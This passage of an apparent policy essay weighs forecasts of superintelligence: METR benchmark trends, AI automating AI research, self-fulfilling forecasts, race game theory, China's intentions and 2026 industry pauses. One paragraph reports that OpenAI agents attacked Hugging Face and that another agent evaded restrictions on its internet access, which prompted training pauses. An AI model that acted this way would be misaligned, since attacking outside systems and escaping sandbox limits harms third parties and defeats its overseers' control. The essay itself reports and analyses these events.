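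Extending the line also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. But outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, and the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

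Witkin objects more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores METR's tasks automatically, mistakes usually have minor consequences, and the models don't have to deal with anyone else. He also says that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as typical programmers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that grew with task length would be more serious, and nobody can rule it out because METR timed so few long tasks.

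Cautious readings of the trend can also be wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's prediction, made early in 2026, that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month after the prediction, Opus 4.6 was halfway there.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that equates five points with one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's results, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both measures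 rely on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The index also defines no score for superintelligence, and nobody knows how many points above the best human would count.

In November, METR published a harder set of tests that includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

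### AI that works on AI

The forecast depends heavily on AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could sustain a trend that people alone could not. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

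An update in November, also called *Research acceleration*, gives success rates for agents working alone inside the company. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long. Taken at face value, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months.

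The figures may overstate the agents' abilities. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Most researchers credited people with the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, though some who worked on its initial training had developed ideas in conversation with an agent.

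Naam uses the same kind of data against the forecast. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capability index are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Some of the difference is expected, because METR measures how long tasks take capable programmers who are new to the problem, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than would be expected from the benchmarks.

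This is the best evidence that benchmark trends exaggerate progress in real work, but it doesn't show that the progress is small. The agents that are 80 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person up to 16 minutes still complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. An agent that fails half the time is still worth a lot to a company that can spot the failures cheaply.

The most dramatic estimate comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, although the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast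 as before without AI's help.

Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

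There are other explanations too. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change.

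The interviews also suggest why AI that helps individuals a lot may help a company much less. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company's overall progress had only doubled, presumably because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. For a runaway process like the one Good described, each improvement would have to speed up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. One doubling can't show whether this will keep happening.

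### Whether each step pays for itself

In one test, METR compared the value of an AI's research with its cost. Volunteers have been competing since 2024 to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each one per cent of extra speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on the volunteers' work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI was the cheaper choice only for budgets below $3,300 at most, and some of the models were not worth using at any budget. The two best models sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

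In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own cost is lower. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. These researchers evidently find the agents useful, but they work for a company whose business is making better AI.

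Revenue from ordinary customers is better evidence, and at Anthropic it nearly covered operating costs in the third quarter of 2026. But for the argument to hold, the next model, which may cost several times as much to train, must also bring in enough extra revenue to justify the difference. So must every model after it, up to superintelligence.

An insurer with an AI that can process claims may not pay much more for one that can also outthink the best physicists. Drug companies and chip designers might, so ordinary demand could take the technology a long way. But if that demand ran out before anyone built superintelligence, the remaining money would have to come from people who want superintelligence itself or the power it would bring, and superintelligence would no longer be a side effect of ordinary work.

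### Whether anything stops the trend at the human level

There is no obvious reason why progress should stop when AI becomes as good as people. Human intelligence depends on accidents of evolution, such as how large a head can fit through the birth canal. Chess programs passed the best human players and kept improving. METR said in Infobae that it saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But it had changed its mind several times about the possible obstacles and had no confidence in this conclusion.

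The trend may slow without stopping. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that recent growth has been fast partly because companies are spending more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of their spending on computing, companies won't be able to increase that share as quickly, and growth should return to a slower pace.

A more serious obstacle may be the difficulty of checking answers. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check whether an answer is right. If a company wanted to train a model to choose research directions better than any scientist can, no scientist could reliably mark its answers, and waiting to see which directions succeed could take years. Models might therefore become far better than people at mathematics while remaining merely good at judgement.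 METR's November results fit this pattern, although they can't show whether it will last.

Such a model could be extremely useful or dangerous without being superintelligent, so a government that prepared only for superintelligence might not notice how much had already changed.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving but expect its large economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own delays. Factories had electric motors for decades before gaining much from them, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked.

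Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can greatly surpass people at everything. They argue that trained people may already be close to the limit in forecasting elections, for example, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. This argument doesn't settle how far AI could surpass people in science or engineering, but it is a good reason not to assume that AI's success in chess will carry over to every field.

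Narayanan and Kapoor answered readers who took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They also warned against treating disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their thesis. Their argument about adoption is consistent with rapid progress in models, so a good benchmark result does not refute it either. Narayanan repeated the main point in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026).

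Narayanan and Kapoor's later work also addresses the claim that AI will soon automate AI research. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August 2026 essay in their list *At a glance*, describes two case studies. Agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, though METR's failed attempt to get useful test designs from AI suggests the same limitation.

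The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals and law courts but weaker for AI companies, which can use their own systems without waiting for a customer, a regulator or a professional body. OpenAI's researchers ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May. If AI can do the most important parts of AI research, superintelligence could arrive while most of the economy is still learning to use earlier systems. If it can't, Narayanan and Kapoor's longer timescale is more plausible for AI research too.

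### Two sets of dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI becomes better than the best programmers in March 2027, speeds up AI research, and turns into superintelligence around the end of that year. The project defined superintelligence as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It presented 2027 as plausible, not certain, and has since revised its dates.

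In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050. A separate group of people with excellent forecasting records gave 2047.

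The difference in definitions makes the disagreement between the forecasts larger rather than explaining it. A system could meet the Institute's definition and still fall well short of superintelligence, yet the experts expect such a system more than twenty years after the date *AI 2027* gives for superintelligence. The most likely explanation is that the two groups disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. The Institute has itself said that, judging by recent benchmarks, the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

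The slower forecast still supports some planning. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent. A government that accepted this estimate would have good reason to study how superintelligence might follow, but less reason to reorganise its whole economy by 2028.

### When belief helps to make a forecast true

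These forecasts all assume that companies will go on spending enormous sums, which companies may do partly because they believe the forecasts. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising. The article compares the curve with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies used that prediction to plan their research and factories, which helped it hold true for decades.

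Robert Merton named this effect in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". His example is a sound bank whose customers hear a false rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because, like any bank, it doesn't keep enough cash to pay everyone at once. For Merton, the prophecy has to be false at first, but a forecast about superintelligence may be partly right from the start and still become more likely to come true because people believe it.

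Suppose that superintelligence has a 0.6 probability of arriving by a certain date if investment is high, and 0.2 if investment is low. If people believe the forecast, the probability of high investment is 0.9. If they don't, it is 0.3. The probability of arrival is then

- if people believe the forecast: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56
- if they don't: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

Belief alone raises the probability by 24 percentage points, from 32 per cent if nobody is excited about superintelligence to 56 per cent if a forecaster convinces everyone of that figure. Either forecast could therefore be right. Investors can't tell which is correct by studying the technology alone, because the answer depends partly on what they decide.

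The same calculation applies if companies invest because they aim at superintelligence. If dropping the aim lowered the probability of high investment from 0.9 to 0.3, the probability that superintelligence arrives would fall from 0.56 to 0.32. Defenders could then no longer say that superintelligence was equally likely whether or not anyone aimed at it, though they could still say that governments should plan for it.

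Believing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. Merton called a prediction that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy". Suppose that, in the example, there is an even chance that governments that believe the forecast will restrict AI and keep investment low. The probability of high investment then falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the probability of arrival from 0.56 to 0.38. If the chance of restrictions is above two in three, superintelligence is less likely when the forecast is believed than when it is ignored. Forecasters who warn of disaster presumably hope their warnings will have this kind of effect.

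No one knows the real probabilities, and they are hard to estimate because belief, investment and progress rise together. The best evidence would come from a period when investors lost confidence for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis. If progress continued at nearly the same pace during it, the forecast would depend less on belief than the critics suppose.

### Foreseeing and intending

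Someone who says "we only foresee superintelligence" may also be claiming less responsibility for it. Many philosophers see a moral difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. In their standard example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill some people who live nearby. Another kills the same number of people by bombing their homes, to terrify the rest into surrender. Only the second pilot needs people to die for his plan to work.

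The doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Thomas Aquinas, holds that it can be permissible to cause a foreseen harm even when it would be wrong to intend it. This is permissible only if the act is not wrong in itself, the harm is not the means to the good result, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. Many versions also require people to take precautions. The first pilot would still be at fault if the factory made only uniforms, or if he could have bombed it on a night when the neighbours were away.

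Other philosophers reject the distinction. Henry Sidgwick argued that people are responsible for all the consequences they foresee, whether they want them or not. The dispute matters less for AI companies than it might seem, because even a defender of double effect would ask what the company hoped to achieve, whether it was worth the risk, and whether there was a safer way.

OpenAI's position is a coherent example of the distinction. It said in September that its reasons for building an automated researcher do not mean rapid self-improvement by AI is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". In November it added that its reports should not be read as "an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

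The philosopher Michael Bratman suggested that people who intend an outcome look for ways to bring it about and change their plans if it starts to look unlikely, while people who merely foresee it don't. If OpenAI's automated researcher worked well but AI progress didn't speed up, the company would probably treat this as a problem to solve, because it says it wants the researcher to advance deep learning as well as alignment. Faster AI progress is therefore part of what it intends. Whether it also intends progress without human control would depend on what it did when progress and control conflicted.

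Alexandr Wang's warning about superintelligence raises the same issue, because he also runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, the statistician who re-analysed METR's data, supported the thrust of the warning but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop. Although Fithian doubts the precision of the forecast, he takes it very seriously and wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately.

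A company that builds frontier models and a health ministry that trains doctors to deal with AI-designed diseases might both predict superintelligence in 2035. Only the company has to justify helping the forecast come true because, unlike the ministry, it contributes to the outcome, can change its plans, and expects to profit. The ministry is like a town that builds flood defences, and the company is like a landowner upstream who drains a marsh knowing where the water will go. The landowner may have good reasons for draining it and may not want a flood, but the town can still ask him to stop or to help pay for the defences.

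Many people fall between the two. A chip supplier contributes a great deal but doesn't choose what its customers build, and a junior engineer contributes a little and could easily be replaced. Preparing for superintelligence can also make it more likely. A government that trains inspectors and plans for unemployment barely changes the probability, but one that builds huge data centres and lends them to frontier developers raises it, and is responsible for that even if it only wanted to be ready.

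## The claim that someone will build it anyway

When a town asks a landowner to stop draining his marsh, he may answer that his neighbour would drain it anyway. AI companies often say much the same about superintelligence. The answer runs together three claims:

1. If policies stay as they are, someone will probably build superintelligence.
2. No single company or government can prevent this by holding back.
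3. All companies and governments together could not prevent it either.

Fishermen off Newfoundland in the late 1980s could have made the first two claims about the collapse of the cod. Catch limits were too high for the stock to survive, and a skipper who stayed in port would only have left more fish for the others. But Canada could have cut the limits for nearly everyone. It closed the fishery in 1992, which was too late to prevent the collapse.

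The evidence that superintelligence is likely has the same limitation. METR measured its trends, and investors committed their money, while governments let companies train whatever they could afford. Those trends can't show what would happen if the United States and China both forbade superintelligence. The claim that no single actor can prevent superintelligence is also truer of companies than of the American government. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, its rivals would hire its staff, but the government could restrain most of the leading developers at once.

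Only the third claim makes superintelligence inevitable. O'Sullivan complains that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. Giving up that question makes sense only if joint restraint would fail too.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from his 2014 book, is the nearest thing to a general argument that someone will build superintelligence anyway. He suggests that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture is conditional, so it doesn't imply that superintelligence will arrive whatever people decide.

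The condition is easy to satisfy, however. If governments banned large AI models while chip design and neuroscience carried on, development as a whole would not have ceased, and the conjecture would still predict superintelligence eventually. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how this might happen. As algorithms and hardware improve, developers will at some point no longer need huge data centres to surpass today's systems, so any limit becomes harder to enforce.

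But the conjecture gives no date. A limit that held for fifty years would matter a great deal to people alive now, even if it then failed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who think about AI risk often treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay.

### The race as a game

The race argument is that one should build superintelligence because otherwise a worse actor will build it first. A government that accepts this argument assumes that superintelligence could be built soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal who controls it, and that a rival is racing to build it or soon will be.

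Suppose two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each country, and *x* is the value of being the only one to build.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets *x* |
| A builds | A gets *x*, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If *x* is 5, A does better by building, whatever B does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if B restrains, and 2 rather than 0 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, although both could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *x* is 3, A prefers to restrain if B restrains and to build if B builds, so the countries could end up either both restraining or both building. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

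Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because its dangers make winning worse than joint restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

Wanting joint restraint isn't enough to produce it, even when *x* is 3. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A country that wants a joint halt would therefore do better to build if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. Inspections could remove that doubt. When *x* is 5, A does better by building even if it knows that B has kept its word, so a treaty would also need penalties large enough to bring *x*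 below 4.

Beliefs about safety help to determine *x*. In one of Grace's models, building costs a country 1 unit. A country that builds alone takes everything its rival owns, worth 10, but if anyone builds, there is a chance *d* that everybody loses 10 instead. The average gain from building alone is then

−1 − 10*d* + 10(1 − *d*) = 9 − 20*d*.

Grace sets *d* at 50 per cent, which makes the gain −1. That is worse than the 0 each country gets if neither builds, so a country should do whatever its rival does. By the same formula, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if *d* is below 45 per cent. If *d* is above 90 per cent, a country should not build even if its rival does.

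Those thresholds depend on counting extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 50 units, the gain from building alone is 9 − 60*d*, and the prisoner's dilemma ends when *d* reaches 15 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams. Two governments could both accept his estimate and still disagree about whether to race if only one of them thinks foreign domination is nearly as bad as extinction.

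Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want to show that racing is in nobody's interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Then they lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of its risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing no longer dominates.

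On these numbers, though, racing leaves a country no worse off if its rival restrains, and better off by 1 if its rival races. Any doubt about whether the rival will restrain is therefore a reason to race. The argument works only if racing alone is worse for a country than joint restraint. That would be true if extinction were much worse than a rival's victory, a possibility they mention but set aside. They also reply that a country's choice affects its rival's. If one side races, the other is more likely to decide that it must too. The table leaves this out because it treats the two choices as independent.

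Their doubts about domination are well founded. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep while spies can copy the model. They place AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level five would keep out the best-resourced states. A country that races may therefore be building a system that its rival will also get.

Racing can be a mistake even when the rival is certain to race. In another of Grace's models, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and AI that nobody has made safe has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Half of any safety work benefits the other side. A country's best choice is then to put all its effort into safety, even though it has no chance of winning, because this makes the rival's system much safer. Grace admits that her models are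 crude and that the answer changes with the numbers.

### Whether China is racing

The race argument also assumes that a rival is racing, and American officials nearly always mean China. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, wrote that the story of a race between the two countries for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He found nothing in Chinese rhetoric, or in public evidence about investment and resources, to support the view that China is racing to AGI, though he does see a race among American companies.

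China's published plans mostly support his claim. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed Washington. But the AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI" than to a machine that overtakes people.

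In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke add that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that current methods will be enough for AGI. The Transformer article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so these sources are not independent.

Some evidence, however, suggests Chinese interest in building AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to both the development and the risks of general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to reach AGI. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, but it would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, and Transformer reports no government move to centralise computing power.

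The Chinese government is competing in AI, but it has not committed to superintelligence any more than the American government has. This weakens the race argument without refuting it. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies might continue and build superintelligence later, even if their government had not made it a goal. But the American government would have more time to negotiate than talk of a race suggests.

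If the fastest race is among American companies, Congress could slow all of them with one law, and none would have to fear that a domestic rival would press ahead. That leaves China as their main reason for objecting, and they cite it often. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Such a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, but officials have good reason to check this one.

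Talk of a race may also help start one. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This was only one remark, but it fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prediction.

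### Taking the rivalry seriously

A government can take the rivalry seriously without concluding that it should race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance to face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Besides deterrence, they want states to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors.

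Deterrence by sabotage is attractive because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Suppose building alone is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 4. If the rival has an even chance of wrecking the project and leaving the builder with 2, building alone is worth only 3.5 on average. Each side then does better to hold back as long as the other does, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

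Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but see two problems. Sabotaging data centres would slow AI, but algorithms and chips would keep improving. And if the leading projects became secure against cyberattack, the only option left would be to bomb them, which would risk a wider war.

The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose also faces the problem of verification. A state has to know what is happening inside a rival's data centre before it can decide whether to attack, but this is hard to tell because the same chips can be used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. People who reject a treaty because nobody could check compliance should have the same doubt about deterrence, where a mistake could kill people.

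### What people have declined to build

Grace argues that societies often hold back from valuable technology, sometimes foolishly. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments on combining DNA from different species until they had agreed on safety rules. Her examples also show that commercial pressure can be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

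Human reproductive cloning is the most encouraging case. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, so a human clone is probably within reach, yet nobody has shown that one exists. Many countries ban the practice, but the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it is not binding and the American Congress has never passed a ban. Disgust, professional rules and the fear of deformed babies seem to have been enough to prevent it. Grace thinks countries often reach similar rules without a treaty. She says that if superintelligence were obviously fatal to whoever built it, people might need no more coordination to avoid building it than they need to avoid eating sand.

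The comparison with cloning is weaker than it first appears, because very few people want a clone. Couples who can't conceive have other options, and an army gains nothing from a baby who will take twenty years to grow up. A clinic that breaks the rules adds one child to the world, but a laboratory that secretly builds superintelligence may make everyone else's restraint useless. Companies have also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and they and their investors would fight to protect that money.

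Weapons are a closer comparison. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and inspectors help to keep it that way. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing it. Frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons in how easily it can be monitored, at least for now, because it needs specialised chips from a few suppliers and data centres that satellites can see. Monitoring will become harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

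### Restraint and calls for it in 2026

In 2026 the leading companies showed that they could pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September another OpenAI agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

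These pauses refute the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. But they followed particular failures and lasted weeks, and neither company gave up its plans. In February, Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that in that case the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, which makes the race argument part of its safety policy.

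Dario Amodei tried to change the competition itself with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Admitting evaluators restricts a company much less than slowing down, so these promises are weak evidence of whether the companies would restrain themselves if their rivals did.

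On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a US-China dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. The dialogue sets no limits on anyone's models, and the next day Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Even so, the dialogue counts against the claim that China will not talk. Grace had pointed out in 2022 that if America would slow down were it not for China, China could propose that they slow down together.

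Alexandr Wang has been on several sides of this argument. In January 2025, when he ran Scale AI, he told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*. On 22 November 2026, by then at Meta, he posted his warning that superintelligence was arriving.

His evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he had found with Claude. The proof was still under scrutiny, though The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* cites a *Scientific American* report that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Wang concluded that the remaining obstacles to AI far surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", according to TheWrap's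 *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Experimentation could be a large obstacle in medicine, where a trial may take years no matter how clever its designer is.

He also called the industry's belief in inevitability lazy thinking. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces his follow-up from a day later, which restates the point: "What I *am* saying is this path is not inevitable." Wang still thinks superintelligence is likely on what he calls the "default path", but he believes the industry could leave that path. He thinks this would probably take different actions by "the whole industry", and doubts that one company could bring it about alone.

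He is less clear about what he wants instead. "This path" could mean building superintelligence or only the way companies are going about it, and his hope for technology that gives everyone "greater agency and empowerment" fits either reading. He did mention one concrete proposal, Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Even a small share of Meta's computing power would be enormous, and satellites can't show what each chip is being used for. Evaluators inside each company could check this if the company gave them access to its computing records.

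## How laws and proposals could state the goal

Alexandr Wang has not said what AI companies should aim at if they leave the default path. A government has to state a goal when it writes a law or a research budget, because its officials need to know what to pay for and when to stop. By late 2026, politicians, companies and campaigners had suggested calling all AI "Super Intelligence", banning superintelligence, building only a safe or humane kind, choosing narrower goals such as new medicines, and planning for superintelligence without pursuing it. These suggestions differ in what they would fund and how anyone would judge success or failure.

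### Renaming

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. As far as the law allows, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Statutes keep their wording, and agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

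The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the old term came into use, according to the full text in Hindustan Times. Trump had given the United Nations another reason a week earlier, that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times reports that he also wanted to improve AI's reputation. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

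The executive order applies the name "super intelligence" to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, however simple the system. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), summarises the legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Spam filters and banks' credit-scoring programs both fit this definition.

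Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". Until September, most researchers would have accepted an official's statement that superintelligence did not yet exist. In the government's new vocabulary that statement is false, and there is no other word for the hypothetical system. Only capital letters and a space distinguish the two meanings in writing, and they sound the same in speech. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States had clarified how its police could respond to "harmful uses of superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He was talking about software that people already use, but the announcement would have been alarming if he had meant the word in Bostrom's sense.

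The government doesn't use the new term consistently either. Six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order, but their commitments concern only frontier models. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. It is unclear from the name whether the force's remit is AI in general, including tools such as spam filters, or only frontier models, or only machines that outthink everyone.

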